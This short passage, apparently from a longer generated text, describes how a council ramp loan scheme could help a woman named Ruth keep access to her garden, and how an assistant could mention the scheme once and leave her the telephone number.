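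A loan scheme would remove much of the difficulty. If the council could lend her a ramp and deliver it the next day, Ruth could give up her own and still have a way to get to the garden. The assistant would need to tell her once that the scheme existed and leave the telephone number where she could find it.
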